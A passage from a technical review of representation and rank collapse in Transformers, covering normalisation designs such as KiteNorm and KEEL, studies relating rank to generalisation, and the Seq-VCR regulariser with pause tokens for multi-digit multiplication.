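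For ReLU, the average output is $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$ and the average squared output is ½, so the shared component makes up $1/\pi$, or 32%, of the squared length of each block's average output vector. The cosine similarity between the average vectors of any two blocks should then be 0.318, and Everett measured 0.320. The sum of aligned vectors grows in proportion to depth, while the sum of unrelated ones grows only with the square root of depth, so the shared direction eventually dominates.

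The second matrix rotates each block's average into a different random direction before it enters the stream, and the similarity falls to zero. After 512 blocks of width 256 with one matrix, the strongest direction held essentially all of the squared length, and the effective rank was about 2. With two matrices, the strongest direction held 70%, and the effective rank was about half the width. Each row of the measured matrix came from a different input, so the loss of rank is dimensional collapse.

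Normalising the input of a one-matrix branch does not prevent the build-up, because the activation creates a new positive average at the output. Subtracting the average after the activation prevents it, as does using an activation such as tanh, whose outputs average zero.

This collapse did little harm in training. The hidden states of one-matrix networks started at an effective rank of about 2, but with RMSNorm on the input of each branch, these networks came within a percentage point of two-matrix networks on the image task described below, at every depth up to 1,000 blocks. Low rank in the hidden states therefore does not by itself prevent training, at least on an easy task.

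### Why the hidden layer is wider than the model

A feedforward branch with model width $d$ and hidden width $m$ has the Jacobian $W_\text{down}\, D\, W_\text{up}$, where $D$ is the diagonal matrix of activation derivatives. For any given token, ReLU switches off about half of the hidden units, which leaves about $m/2$ rows of $W_\text{up}$. These rows can span all $d$ directions only if the hidden layer is at least twice as wide as the model ($m \ge 2d$). BERT-Base has 3,072 hidden units, so if it used ReLU, about 1,536 would stay active, twice the 768 needed.

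At exactly twice the width, the surviving rows reach full rank but treat some directions far more weakly than others. A result from random matrix theory, the Marchenko–Pastur law, gives the spread. With $\gamma = m/(2d)$, the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value of the surviving rows is

$$\frac{1 + 1/\sqrt{\gamma}}{1 - 1/\sqrt{\gamma}}$$

The threshold is infinite at twice the width, 5.8 at the usual factor of four and 3.0 at a factor of eight. The thresholds for the smoother activations GELU and SiLU are only approximate, at about 2.2 and 2.6, because these functions weaken directions without deleting them. Everett leaves open the case of gated activations, which many current language models use.

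The threshold applies only to the feedforward branch. A skip connection carries directions that the branch loses, so a network with narrower hidden layers can still train. In the following experiment, the hidden layers were no wider than the model, which is at most half the width the threshold requires, and every Pre-Norm network trained.

### What initial rank predicted on CIFAR-10

Everett trained Pre-Norm and Post-Norm networks of 12 to 384 blocks on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, using several initial weight scales and learning rates from 0.00003 to 0.01. Pre-Norm networks kept an effective rank above 20% of the width and trained in every setting. When the initial rank of a Post-Norm network was 1–2% of the width, its accuracy dropped towards the 10% expected from guessing. Milder collapse lowered accuracy by several percentage points.

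The range of usable learning rates shrank before accuracy fell. The table lists the largest learning rate at which a network reached at least 40% accuracy.

| Blocks | Pre-Norm, all weight scales | Post-Norm, weight scale 0.5 | Post-Norm, weight scale 1 | Post-Norm, weight scale 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| 48 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.0003 | 0.0001 |
| 96 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | none |
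| 192 | 0.01 | 0.0003 | none | none |
| 384 | 0.01 | 0.00003 | none | none |

Initial Jacobian rank thus predicted well which networks trained. However, shallow networks already do well on CIFAR-10, so the test shows whether a deep network trains at all but not whether it benefits from its depth. The smallest learning rate tried was 0.00003, and some of the failed networks might have trained at a lower one. Everett's networks also had no attention and were not trained on language, and their rank was measured only before training.

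### Post-Norm collapse in a language model

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) studied attention, language data and the course of training together in *Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse*. They trained 48-layer models with about 180 million parameters on C4, a collection of web text. They measured token similarity as $1 - D$, where $D$ is the distance from the row mean, so identical tokens score 1.

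Before training, attention causes most of the collapse. For 2,048 tokens with a similarity of 0.5, their formula gives a rise in similarity of 0.026 from one attention layer. The feedforward block lowers similarity by at most about 0.011. The rise from attention depends on the strength of the attention output relative to the residual stream. Like the feedforward ratio, this relative strength stays constant with depth in Post-Norm and shrinks in Pre-Norm. When Wang and colleagues subtracted the uniform average over earlier tokens from the attention weights, most of the growth in similarity disappeared.

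Whether a Post-Norm model then collapsed depended on the learning rate. At a peak rate of 0.0006, it trained normally for all 40,000 steps. At 0.0008, similarity and loss rose sharply around step 2,644. The residual vectors entering each normalisation had grown longer, so the normalisation divided the gradient by a larger number. Within about ten steps, gradients in the early layers fell by orders of magnitude and became too small to undo the collapse. In runs at higher rates, the loss stayed close to that of a model that predicts tokens only from their overall frequency.

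Both runs used the same architecture and initial weight scale, so starting rank alone cannot explain why one collapsed. The result fits the shrinking range of usable rates on CIFAR-10, where depth and normalisation also determined how much training a network could withstand. Wang and colleagues do not explain what triggers the jump at a particular step.

### KiteNorm

Lowering the branch-to-skip ratio is one way to repair Post-Norm. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (Chen and Wei, 2026) introduced KEEL, which multiplies the skip by the number $L$ of attention and feedforward sublayers before normalising. Chen and Wei argue that each normalisation in ordinary Post-Norm shrinks the gradient on the skip path by a factor of about $\sqrt{2}$, so 96 sublayers scale it by $2^{-48}$. With KEEL, the total factor is $(1 + 1/L^2)^{-L/2}$, which is close to 1. The argument ignores gradients that pass through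 branches. In their experiments, KEEL beat Pre-Norm in models of more than 1,000 sublayers.

*KiteNorm* (Trochelmann, Movahedi and colleagues, November 2026) shrinks the branch instead. It multiplies each branch by $1/(2L)$, where $L$ is now the number of layers, each with two sublayers. The normalisation cancels any factor common to branch and skip, so only their relative strength affects its output. At 48 layers the multiplier is 0.010, about a tenth of the $1/\sqrt{2L}$ that would hold the initial Jacobian rank constant with depth.

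They had noticed that hidden states grew and tokens became alike at the same time when a 12-layer Post-Norm model trained at a high learning rate. Small branch scales reversed both trends before the model diverged. KiteNorm also adds a penalty to the loss, to stop the hidden states from growing again later:

$$\text{mean of } \max(0,\; \sigma^2 - 1)$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a token's entries just before the outer normalisation. The penalty is zero as long as this variance is at most 1. It discourages larger variances because LayerNorm multiplies the length of the gradient passing back through it by at most its largest learned scale divided by $\sigma$. With a scale of 1 and $\sigma = 4$, at most a quarter of the gradient's length gets through. Each branch also has its own input normalisation, and each normalisation uses one learned scale and one learned shift for all dimensions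 instead of the usual separate values for each.

The table gives each design's best perplexity across the learning rates tested. The Pre-Norm baseline scales each branch's initial output weights by $1/\sqrt{2L}$, as GPT-2 does, so it also lowers the ratio.

| Model | KiteNorm | Pre-Norm | KEEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 layers | 24.83 | 26.66 | 27.64 |
| 48 layers | 19.08 | 20.24 | 20.32 |
| 96 layers | 16.19 | 16.76 | 16.89 |
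| 16 layers, 1.3 billion parameters | 14.93 | 15.46 | not tested |

Ordinary Post-Norm reached only 24.81 at 48 layers. KiteNorm's lead over Pre-Norm shrinks from 0.07 nats at 12 layers to 0.03 at 96, but KiteNorm also tolerates higher learning rates. At a learning rate of 0.005, the 1.3-billion-parameter Pre-Norm model diverged, while KiteNorm still trained. KEEL's ranking depends on the training schedule. When Trochelmann and colleagues doubled the warm-up, the initial phase in which the learning rate rises, KEEL reached 19.83 at 48 layers, which was better than Pre-Norm (20.14) but worse than KiteNorm (19.12).

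Experiments with the branch scale show the trade-off that Everett describes. In 24-layer Post-Norm models with the variance penalty but without the other changes, a branch scale of 0.05 gave a best perplexity of 24.38, compared with 24.94 for 0.02 and 26.24 for 0.01. But at a learning rate of 0.01, the 0.05 model diverged while the other two trained. The penalty matters later in training, as a 96-layer KiteNorm model without it diverged after a long stable period.

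These results support using a small ratio to stabilise Post-Norm, but they do not show that a higher Jacobian rank causes the better perplexity, because the researchers measured token similarity, not the Jacobian. Another of their experiments shows that a high Jacobian rank at initialisation does not guarantee that tokens stay distinct. Peri-Norm normalises the input and output of each branch but not the residual stream, so by Everett's account its Jacobian should keep its rank. Yet in a 12-layer Peri-Norm model trained at a learning rate of 0.01, the tokens became nearly alike in most layers.

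## Whether low rank predicts poorer generalisation

Severe collapse can keep a network from training at all. Among models that do train, the question is whether lower rank goes with worse predictions on new text and worse results on new tasks. Studies that followed models through training found strong correlations between rank and ability, though not always in the same direction. Kulkarni and colleagues trained 108 small models under controlled settings and found that the settings accounted for most of the correlation.

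### Rank during pretraining

In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues measured rank in checkpoints saved during the pretraining of the OLMo-2 and Pythia models. At each checkpoint, they ran 15,000 web texts through the model and used the last token's final hidden states to compute α and RankMe (here based on squared singular values). The loss fell almost steadily, but the rank went through three phases.

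| Phase | Rank | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | falls quickly while the learning rate rises | very little; it repeats itself and ignores the context |
| Entropy-seeking | rises two- to threefold | short word sequences that are common in the training data |
| Compression-seeking | falls again while α rises | answers that depend on a longer context |

To measure how well a model had learned short sequences, the researchers compared it with a counting model, which finds the longest stretch of preceding text that also occurs in the training data and predicts whatever followed it there. On TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, about 89% of these stretches were at most five tokens long. The agreement between the two models rose during the entropy-seeking phase, peaked near its end and then levelled off or fell slightly. Accuracy on TriviaQA rose sharply at about that point, while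 accuracy on SciQ, a multiple-choice science test, improved throughout both phases.

Over the whole of pretraining, better models therefore often had a lower rank. Across the checkpoints of five Pythia models, the correlation between SciQ accuracy and RankMe ranged from −0.64 to −0.89, and in OLMo-2 1B it was −0.62. These correlations are weak evidence that compression helps, because any two quantities that drift steadily during training will correlate.

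Another experiment shows how rank can fall without harm. When Li and colleagues kept only the ten strongest directions of the hidden states, SciQ accuracy in Pythia 1B fell from 84% to 23%, about chance for four answers. When they removed those ten directions and kept the rest, accuracy was 85%. The weaker directions held what the model needed for this task. One growing direction can lower the effective rank while leaving them intact, as in a layer where one token has a very large norm.

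### Why rank might rise and then fall

To explain the phases, the researchers analysed a much simpler network, in which a linear map turns each input into a feature vector and a second matrix turns the features into a score for each class. Under gradient descent, each singular value of the two matrices grows at a rate proportional to its own size and to the prediction error along its direction. Frequent classes contribute most of the early error, so the network separates them before the rare ones, and the rank rises as their directions grow. If there are more classes than dimensions, the rare classes have to share directions that are already strong. These directions then grow faster than the others, and the rank falls.

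The last phase disappeared when all classes were equally frequent, when the network had three dimensions for four classes, or when the researchers replaced the usual cross-entropy loss with squared error. In a language model, too, some tokens are far more common than others and the vocabulary is much larger than the width. The toy network has no attention or nonlinear layers, so it shows that these conditions can produce the phases but not that they do so in OLMo or Pythia.

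### Rank after pretraining

Developers adapt a pretrained model in further stages. Li and colleagues followed the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3.1, which starts from Llama 3.1, through three of them:

- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example answers. RankMe rose.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to favour the better of two answers. RankMe rose.
- Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to maths problems. RankMe fell.

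On the AMC-23 maths competition problems, the model after 2,400 steps of RLVR beat the model before RLVR when each had 16 attempts per problem. With 256 attempts, the order reversed. The researchers estimated these scores from 512 attempts per problem. If $c$ of the 512 are correct, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{512-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{512}{k}$$

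A problem with four correct attempts scores 0.12 at $k = 16$ and 0.94 at $k = 256$. A model that solves many problems occasionally therefore does well at 256, while one that solves fewer problems reliably does well at 16. The result suggests that RLVR made the model more reliable and less varied. The lower rank is consistent with this, but we cannot tell from one series of checkpoints whether rank caused the change.

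Higher rank did not always come with better generalisation. The researchers fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B from different points in pretraining on Anthropic-HH, a set of conversations with an assistant. With more pretraining, RankMe rose and performance on held-out Anthropic-HH conversations improved. On AlpacaFarm, a different set of conversations, the loss levelled off or got slightly worse.

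They also fine-tuned the same checkpoints on AlpacaFarm and had a language model compare these versions with the Anthropic-HH versions on a related test. The Anthropic-HH version won 14% of comparisons for early checkpoints and 9% for late ones. The later checkpoints were more sensitive to the fine-tuning data. They were not worse at conversation in general, since their Anthropic-HH versions won nearly half of their comparisons with the Anthropic-HH version of the final checkpoint.

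### Spectra inside feedforward blocks

In *NerVE*, Jha and Reagen (2026) argue more directly that high rank goes with good predictions. They measured spectra in the hidden layer of feedforward blocks, just before and just after the activation function. To form each matrix, they pooled all tokens in a batch and subtracted the average row. In GPT-2 models, the activation raised the entropy and the participation ratio, spreading the variance over more directions.

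The researchers trained GPT-2 models with 125 million parameters on Python code, with hidden layers from one to eight times the model width. Within each run, the correlation of both scores with validation loss was between −0.97 and −0.99 before the activation and between −0.84 and −0.95 after it. Across the eight widths, the correlations between final scores and perplexities were also mostly stronger than −0.9. They conclude that short trial runs could be used to rank designs before full training.

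Neither correlation isolates the effect of rank. Within a run, the loss falls and the rank rises as training goes on, so a strong correlation is nearly guaranteed. Across widths, the participation ratio in the Pre-Norm models grew roughly in proportion to hidden width, but wider networks also have more parameters, which alone would lower the loss. In ReLU networks without normalisation, the correlation between pre-activation entropy and perplexity across widths was only 0.03, while the post-activation correlation stayed at −0.99.

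In one of Jha and Reagen's own comparisons, the model with the higher rank had worse perplexity. They trained normalisation-free models with different constraints on the feedforward weights. Fixing the length of each weight vector raised the participation ratio after the activation above 600 and gave a perplexity of 3.12. Limiting the largest singular value of each weight matrix gave a ratio of about 200 and a perplexity of 3.00. Jha and Reagen attribute the worse result to a few directions that stayed dominant despite the high ratio.

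Their comparison uses the same network for each optimiser. AdamW, the usual choice, is Adam with weight decay. Muon reshapes each update so that it changes a weight matrix by a similar amount in every direction, and Dion uses a related method. The table gives the perplexities of GPT-2 models on web text.

| Optimiser | 350 million parameters, 512 tokens of context | 160 million, 512 tokens | 160 million, 1,024 tokens |
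|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 33.24 | 39.26 | 34.33 |
| Dion | 27.68 | 33.60 | 29.34 |
| Muon | 25.68 | 30.95 | 27.09 |

With AdamW, the activations in early feedforward blocks collapsed onto a few directions before the activation function, which then restored part of the lost spread. Muon kept the spread high throughout. Dion had the highest participation ratios in the early blocks, but the optimisers' ranking by perplexity matched their ranking by participation ratio in the middle blocks.

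Muon's lead over AdamW in the larger model is 0.26 nats, a large gap for models of the same size. Yet an optimiser changes how every weight develops, so better training could have separately produced the better spectrum and the lower perplexity. Jha and Reagen acknowledge that their scores do not directly predict quality on downstream tasks.

### What 108 controlled models showed

Kulkarni and colleagues designed their study to separate rank from the settings that affect it. They trained six-layer OLMo-style models with 4 to 75 million non-embedding parameters on 8 to 128 billion tokens. They varied batch size, weight decay, learning rate and how far the learning rate fell by the end of training. For each model they computed the effective rank of the unembedding matrix and of the last token's final hidden states, both from unsquared singular values.

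Lower loss generally went with a higher rank of the unembedding matrix, but there were exceptions in both directions:

- Among the 28-million-parameter models with a loss near 5, the rank ranged from 40% to 80% of its maximum. Among the 4-million-parameter models with a loss around 6.5, it ranged from 10% to 80%.
- The worst models were not the most collapsed. They had high learning rates that fell only to a tenth of their peak.
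- Many models with a high rank still did badly, especially those with few training tokens and large batches.
- Some of the best models had a fairly low rank.

The next table gives Spearman correlations between rank and loss. These compare only the order of the models. A negative value means that a higher rank goes with a lower loss. The adjusted values control for all the training settings.

| Test | Unembedding matrix, raw | Unembedding matrix, adjusted | Final hidden states, raw | Final hidden states, adjusted |
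|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text like the training data | −0.70 | −0.26 | 0.77 | −0.05 |
| Program code from another collection | −0.67 | −0.22 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| Fine-tuning on Python code | −0.63 | −0.20 | 0.91 | −0.68 |
| Fine-tuning on web pages about maths | −0.64 | −0.22 | 0.91 | −0.31 |

The raw correlations suggest that high rank is good in the unembedding matrix but bad in the final hidden states, so the conclusion depends on which matrix is studied. Model size probably explains much of the result for the hidden states, because small models have higher losses and narrow models tend to have a higher rank relative to their width.

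After adjustment, most of the correlations are weak. Adding the rank of the unembedding matrix to a model that used only size, compute and token count raised the explained variance in loss by at most about one percentage point. The exception is fine-tuning on Python code, where a higher rank of the final hidden states correlated with a lower loss even after adjustment (−0.68), and adding this rank raised the explained variance by five percentage points. The correlation was much weaker for the maths pages, so it may be specific to one dataset.

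The loss on text like the training data predicted performance on other text better than any of the rank scores did. Neither that loss nor the rank scores reliably predicted the fine-tuning loss. After fine-tuning on Python, all models had a similar loss on the original data, though the heavily collapsed models with low weight decay tended to do best.

### How training settings change rank and loss

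The settings affect both rank and loss, but not in a consistent way.

| Change in training | Rank of the unembedding matrix | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Larger batches | rises | falls, then rises slightly |
| Stronger weight decay | rises | worse in the smallest models; better in larger ones at moderate strength |
| Higher learning rate | hardly changes | changes a lot, in a direction that depends on model size |
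| Learning rate ends at 10% of its peak instead of near zero | rises | worse |
| More training tokens | rises | better |

Higher rank goes with lower loss among models that differ mainly in the number of training tokens, but with higher loss among models that differ in the final learning rate. The effect of training tokens is hard to interpret because Kulkarni and colleagues gave all these models the same number of training steps, so models with more tokens also had larger batches, which raise the rank by themselves.

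The frequency of tokens offers a likely reason why small batches lower the rank. When a model predicts the next token from a hidden state $h$, the gradient for row $w_i$ of the unembedding matrix is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_i} = (p_i - y_i)\,h$$

Here $p_i$ is the predicted probability of token $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if token $i$ is the correct answer and 0 otherwise. Training moves the row of the correct token towards $h$ and every other row slightly away from it. The row of a common token often moves towards $h$, but the row of a rare token almost always moves away, and from largely the same hidden states as the rows of other rare tokens. The rows of rare tokens therefore drift in similar directions, which lowers the rank of the matrix.

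The batch size determines how often a rare token's row receives a gradient from the token's own occurrences. A token that occurs once in 100,000 tokens appears 0.66 times on average in a batch of 32 texts with 2,048 tokens each, and about half of all such batches do not contain it. A batch of 512 texts contains it about ten times on average and almost always includes it at least once, so the update for its row is more balanced at every step. Kulkarni and colleagues consider this explanation plausible but did not test it directly.

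Weight decay counteracts the drift by limiting how far a few directions can outgrow the rest, but it also limits what a very small model can store. This would explain why the models with 4 and 8 million parameters did best with weak weight decay, even though their unembedding matrices collapsed.

### Small models that get worse late in training

Pythia models with up to 160 million parameters get worse towards the end of pretraining, a problem known as saturation. Earlier researchers blamed the low rank of the unembedding matrix, but they had studied almost only Pythia. Kulkarni and colleagues therefore trained an OLMo model with the same configuration as Pythia-14M. The only difference in architecture was that OLMo's feedforward block comes after attention and can use its output, whereas in Pythia the two read the same input and add their outputs together.

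| Model | Rank of the unembedding matrix | Loss late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | drops sharply near the end | rises |
| OLMo-14M, same training conditions | does not collapse | stays stable |
| OLMo-14M, 8 billion tokens, batches of 32 | falls gradually to a much lower level | stays stable |

The third model shows that a low rank does not have to raise the loss. The comparison does not show what caused the problem in Pythia. Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that the parallel layers may contribute. They also found that the largest singular value of the unembedding matrix was much higher in Pythia-14M than in their own models, which points to unstable training. A sudden drop in rank may matter more than a low rank, so a drop could still be a warning sign even if a low rank is harmless by itself.

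### Collapsed models and quantisation

The collapsed models did badly after quantisation, which saves memory by storing a model's weights with fewer bits but introduces small rounding errors. Among the models with 4 million parameters, the loss after quantisation rose almost steadily as the rank of the unembedding matrix fell. Some of these models, trained with low weight decay, predicted text well before quantisation despite an extremely low rank, but their loss rose sharply afterwards. After quantisation, the 4-million-parameter model trained on 128 billion tokens did worse than models trained on fewer tokens.

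The effect was weaker at 28 million parameters and inconsistent at 75 million. Across all model sizes, the adjusted correlation between rank and loss after quantisation was only −0.28. Low weight decay again accompanied the effect, so the damage could come from the collapsed unembedding matrix or from other effects of weak decay on the weights. A heavily collapsed unembedding matrix is still a good reason to test a very small model early if it will be quantised.

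### Compression in image models depends on the data

Rank also depends on the training data, so comparing the ranks of models trained on different datasets is risky. Awadhiya trained the same 12-layer vision Transformer on three image datasets with DINO, a method that needs no labels, and measured the effective rank at each layer as a share of the 384 dimensions.

| Images | Size in pixels | Lowest effective rank in layers 2–4 |
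|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, small pictures of objects | 32 × 32 | about 23% |
| Tiny ImageNet, larger pictures of objects | 64 × 64 | 30.5% |
| UC Merced, satellite images | 256 × 256 | about 95% |

On Tiny ImageNet, the rank fell from 58.1% in the first layer to 30.5% and recovered to 92.5% in the last. Awadhiya's explanation is that recognising objects requires a model to discard texture, whereas in satellite images texture is the information that matters.

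However, the datasets also differed in patch size, with patches of 16 by 16 pixels for the satellite images and 4 by 4 for the others. A large colour patch contains 768 numbers and a small one only 48, so the input tokens for the small images could vary in far fewer ways. Patch size alone would not explain why the rank falls and then recovers on Tiny ImageNet, but it could explain part of the gap between datasets.

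Awadhiya also argues that compression should improve generalisation, starting from a bound on the gap between training and test error that grows as $\sqrt{2^{I}/M}$, where $I$ is the information that the representation keeps about the input and $M$ is the number of training examples. Awadhiya treats $I$ as proportional to the effective rank $N$ but then writes the bound as $\sqrt{N/M}$. This does not follow, because if $I$ were proportional to $N$, the bound would grow exponentially with $N$. The experiments do not establish whether compression improves generalisation, because Awadhiya did not report accuracy or directly vary the rank.

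### The gap in the middle layers

Most of the evidence on generalisation concerns the last layer or the unembedding matrix, which Kulkarni and colleagues name as a limitation of their study. Li and colleagues found the same three phases in intermediate layers, but they related only the last layer's rank to task performance. Jha and Reagen examined every layer, but only inside the feedforward blocks, whereas compression valleys occur in the residual stream.

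A trend in effective rank at the last layer may not hold in the middle layers. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) tracked the effective rank of all 28 layers while a model learned to process time series. When the model started from random weights, rank fell in nearly every layer. When it had already learned language, rank fell in the early and late layers but rose in the middle ones.

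*How Language Models Compress and Compare* (Eliasof, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on the middle layers. In 14 language models and 12 multiple-choice tests, the effective rank of the tokens in a prompt was lowest between the first and last layers. In Pythia-410M, this low point was absent before training and developed during it. Of several measures of hidden states, their rank best fit the models' capabilities. However, the 14 models differ in size and training data, so this fit could be confounded in the same way as the raw correlations of Kulkarni and colleagues.

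Eliasof also lowered the rank further in Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B by keeping only the strongest quarter of the directions across tokens at the layer with the lowest rank. Accuracy fell by 7.2 percentage points. Like the SciQ experiment, this shows that the weak directions carry useful information, but not that the model would do better if its rank were higher to begin with. The layer with the lowest rank was not especially sensitive either. In a sweep over nearby layers, the damage to how the last layer relates the answer options peaked within one layer of the lowest-rank layer in only one of 12 settings.

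The low point may largely reflect the first token's very long vector. In Qwen2.5-7B it lies about 11% of the way through the network, close to the depth at which the long vector appears in the related Qwen2 7B. Eliasof repeated the analysis with token vectors scaled to equal length and still found a low point in 91% of cases, but he subtracted the average vector before scaling. In a 100-token prompt whose first vector is 1,000 times as long as the others, the average is about ten times as long as an ordinary vector. Subtracting it gives the ordinary vectors a large shared component, which raises their cosine similarity to about 0.99 even if they were perpendicular before. A test that leaves out the first token's vector, or scales the vectors before subtracting the average, would show how much of the low point remains and whether that part is related to performance.

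## Whether preventing collapse teaches a model arithmetic

In November 2024, Arefin and colleagues proposed that GPT-type models cannot multiply long numbers because their middle layers lack variety, which is the best-known claim that mid-layer collapse makes a model fail. They added a training loss, Seq-VCR (sequential variance-covariance regularisation), to restore that variety. Together with a few dummy tokens in each problem, the loss raised a small model's accuracy on five-digit multiplication from 0% to 99.5%. Other researchers have explained the same failure without appealing to collapse, and some have solved the task without Seq-VCR.

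### Why the middle digits are hard

In these tests the model must write the product directly, with no intermediate steps. Number the digits of both factors from the units upwards, starting at 0. Digit $c_k$ of the product then follows from

$$s_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j, \qquad \hat c_k = s_k + r_{k-1}, \qquad c_k = \hat c_k \bmod 10, \qquad r_k = \lfloor \hat c_k / 10 \rfloor$$

Here $s_k$ is the sum of the products in column $k$, $r_k$ is the carry into the next column (with $r_{-1} = 0$), and $\hat c_k$ is the running sum. For 12 × 34, the column sums are 8, 10 and 3. The second column carries 1, so the running sums are 8, 10 and 4, and the product is 408.

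The middle digits of the answer combine the most products and carries. For a five-digit problem, Arefin and colleagues count only one or two operations for each outermost digit of the ten-digit answer and 13 or 14 for each of the two middle digits. Models that fail at the task get the outer digits right and the middle ones wrong. The researchers hypothesize that collapsed layers cannot work out successive carries and store intermediate results.

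Their evidence for collapse is a sharp drop in matrix entropy in the middle layers of GPT-2 Small on five-digit problems. They computed the entropy from all of a problem's tokens, without centring or rescaling. Plots in the paper's published version show average entropies of at most about 0.5, even with the regulariser. By the paper's formula, that means fewer than two effective directions for a sequence of about 21 tokens. A first-token vector with a very large norm would produce such a value by itself, so the plots do not show whether the digits' hidden states are alike.

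### The Seq-VCR loss

Seq-VCR adapts VICReg, a method for training image models. A learned linear map first turns each hidden state at a chosen layer into a vector of 2,048 numbers. For each position $i$ in the sequence, the method then computes the covariance matrix $C_i$ of these vectors over the problems in a batch, 32 in the multiplication experiments. The loss is

$$L = \frac{1}{T d} \sum_{i=1}^{T} \sum_{k=1}^{d} \Big( \lambda_1 \max\big(0,\; 1 - \sqrt{C_{i,kk} + \eta}\big) + \lambda_2 \sum_{k' \neq k} C_{i,kk'}^2 \Big)$$

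where $T$ is the number of positions, $d$ is 2,048, and $\eta = 0.001$ keeps the calculation stable. Training minimises this loss plus the usual next-token loss.

The variance term penalises any dimension whose standard deviation across problems is below 1. A dimension with variance 0.25 has a standard deviation of 0.5, so its penalty is about 0.5 before weighting. The penalty falls to zero at a standard deviation of 1 and stays there for larger values.

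The covariance term penalises dimensions that vary together. Without it, 2,048 copies of the same number would satisfy the variance term while using a single direction. For multiplication, the weights are $\lambda_1 = 1$ and $\lambda_2 = 0.004$. The small second weight still matters because each dimension can covary with the other 2,047. A covariance of 0.1 with all of them gives a penalty of 2,047 × 0.01 × 0.004, or about 0.08.

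The Seq-VCR loss compares different problems at the same position, so it counteracts dimensional collapse. It does not act directly on the entropy that Arefin and colleagues use to identify collapse, which measures the spread of tokens within one problem. A model could satisfy the loss even if all tokens of a problem shared one vector, as long as that vector differed enough between problems. The linear map learns only from this loss, so it can also magnify a weak direction until the penalty disappears, even if the hidden states barely change. A low loss therefore does not show that the hidden states became more varied, but Arefin and colleagues also measured entropy within problems, and it rose.

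They normally apply the loss at the last layer, where, combined with pause tokens, it gave 99% accuracy on five-digit problems. It gave 98% one layer earlier and 97% at the first layer. It did not work when applied directly to the layers in between, which include most of the layers in the entropy valley, although they suggest that other weights might help.

### What the regulariser achieved

Pause tokens are placeholders without content, but the model computes a hidden state for each one at every layer. This gives attention extra places to gather and store partial results before the first answer digit. Arefin and colleagues placed two pause tokens between the question and the answer, along with a start marker and an end marker. Using four, six or eight instead brought no consistent benefit.

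They fine-tuned a pretrained GPT-2 Small on 808,000 problems of each kind and counted an answer as correct only if every digit was right.

| Training | Four-digit problems | Five-digit problems |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 25% | 0% |
| Pause tokens | 28% | 0% |
| Seq-VCR | 52% | 0% |
| Seq-VCR and pause tokens | 99.2% | 99.5% |
| Written-out intermediate steps | 100% | 100% |

Seq-VCR raised the entropy in the middle layers, but accuracy on five-digit problems stayed at zero when it was used alone, so higher entropy was not sufficient. Pause tokens alone neither restored the entropy nor solved the task. On four-digit problems, Seq-VCR alone did improve accuracy, and combining it with pause tokens gained 74 points, while the separate gains add up to only 30.

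Exact-match scoring can hide partial progress. A model that guesses four middle digits, with a 10% chance of getting each one right, gets the whole answer right about once in 10,000 problems. The training loss fell further with Seq-VCR than without it, so the regulariser probably helped somewhat on five-digit problems too.

The table also cannot show that high entropy is necessary, because the model that learned from written-out steps solved both tasks but was left out of the entropy comparison. Generating those steps is slow, however. On five-digit problems, that model ran at 14% of the plain model's speed, compared with 91% for Seq-VCR with pause tokens.

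The paper compares its score of 99.5% with 44% for GPT-4, which saw five worked examples and wrote out its steps. The comparison, now dated, is between a small model trained for one task and a general model from 2023, whose scores come from an earlier paper.

Results on other tasks are mixed. Arefin and colleagues trained small models from scratch to evaluate arithmetic expressions and to find the length of the longest increasing subsequence in a list of numbers. On both tasks, Seq-VCR alone did nearly as well as Seq-VCR with pause tokens, so the regulariser can be enough in some settings. On GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, GPT-2 Small scored 19.1% with plain fine-tuning, 20.2% with Seq-VCR and pause tokens, and 43.7% with written-out steps. When Arefin and colleagues pretrained GPT-2 Small on web text, Seq-VCR raised the average entropy by 3–5% but left perplexity about the same.

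Llama 3.2 1B went from 0% to 97.4% on five-digit problems in a version labeled only "Seq-VCR", which seems to contradict the zero in the table. But the paper's appendices use the same label for a GPT-2 score of 99% that the main results report only for Seq-VCR combined with pause tokens, so the Llama model may have had pause tokens too.

In slides from March 2025, Arefin and colleagues list two separate requirements for multi-step reasoning: more computation, which pause tokens supply, and more capacity in the representations, which Seq-VCR supplies. This fits the table better than the claim that collapse alone explains the failure. Theory does little to explain the benefit of the pause tokens, though. London and Kanade (2025) proved in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* that these tokens let a Transformer of fixed depth compute more, but the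 gain requires many times more pause tokens than input tokens.

### The long-range explanation

*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, October 2025) attributes the failure to links between distant digits that models do not learn in ordinary training. The running sum $\hat c_k$ depends on every product $a_i b_j$ with $i + j \le k$, so a middle digit of the answer depends on digits from many positions in the question.

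A two-layer model with four attention heads, trained from scratch on four-digit problems with standard training, got about 81% of the digits right but only 1% of the answers. A 12-layer model did no better. The same two-layer design reached 100% with implicit chain-of-thought, which starts with written-out steps in the training data and removes a few tokens of them in each pass until only the question and answer remain.

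Bai and colleagues changed one digit of a factor and recorded how each model's scores for each answer digit moved. In the failing model, middle answer digits did not respond properly to earlier digits they depend on. They also fitted a linear map from the second layer's hidden states to the running sum, and its errors were much smaller in the successful model.

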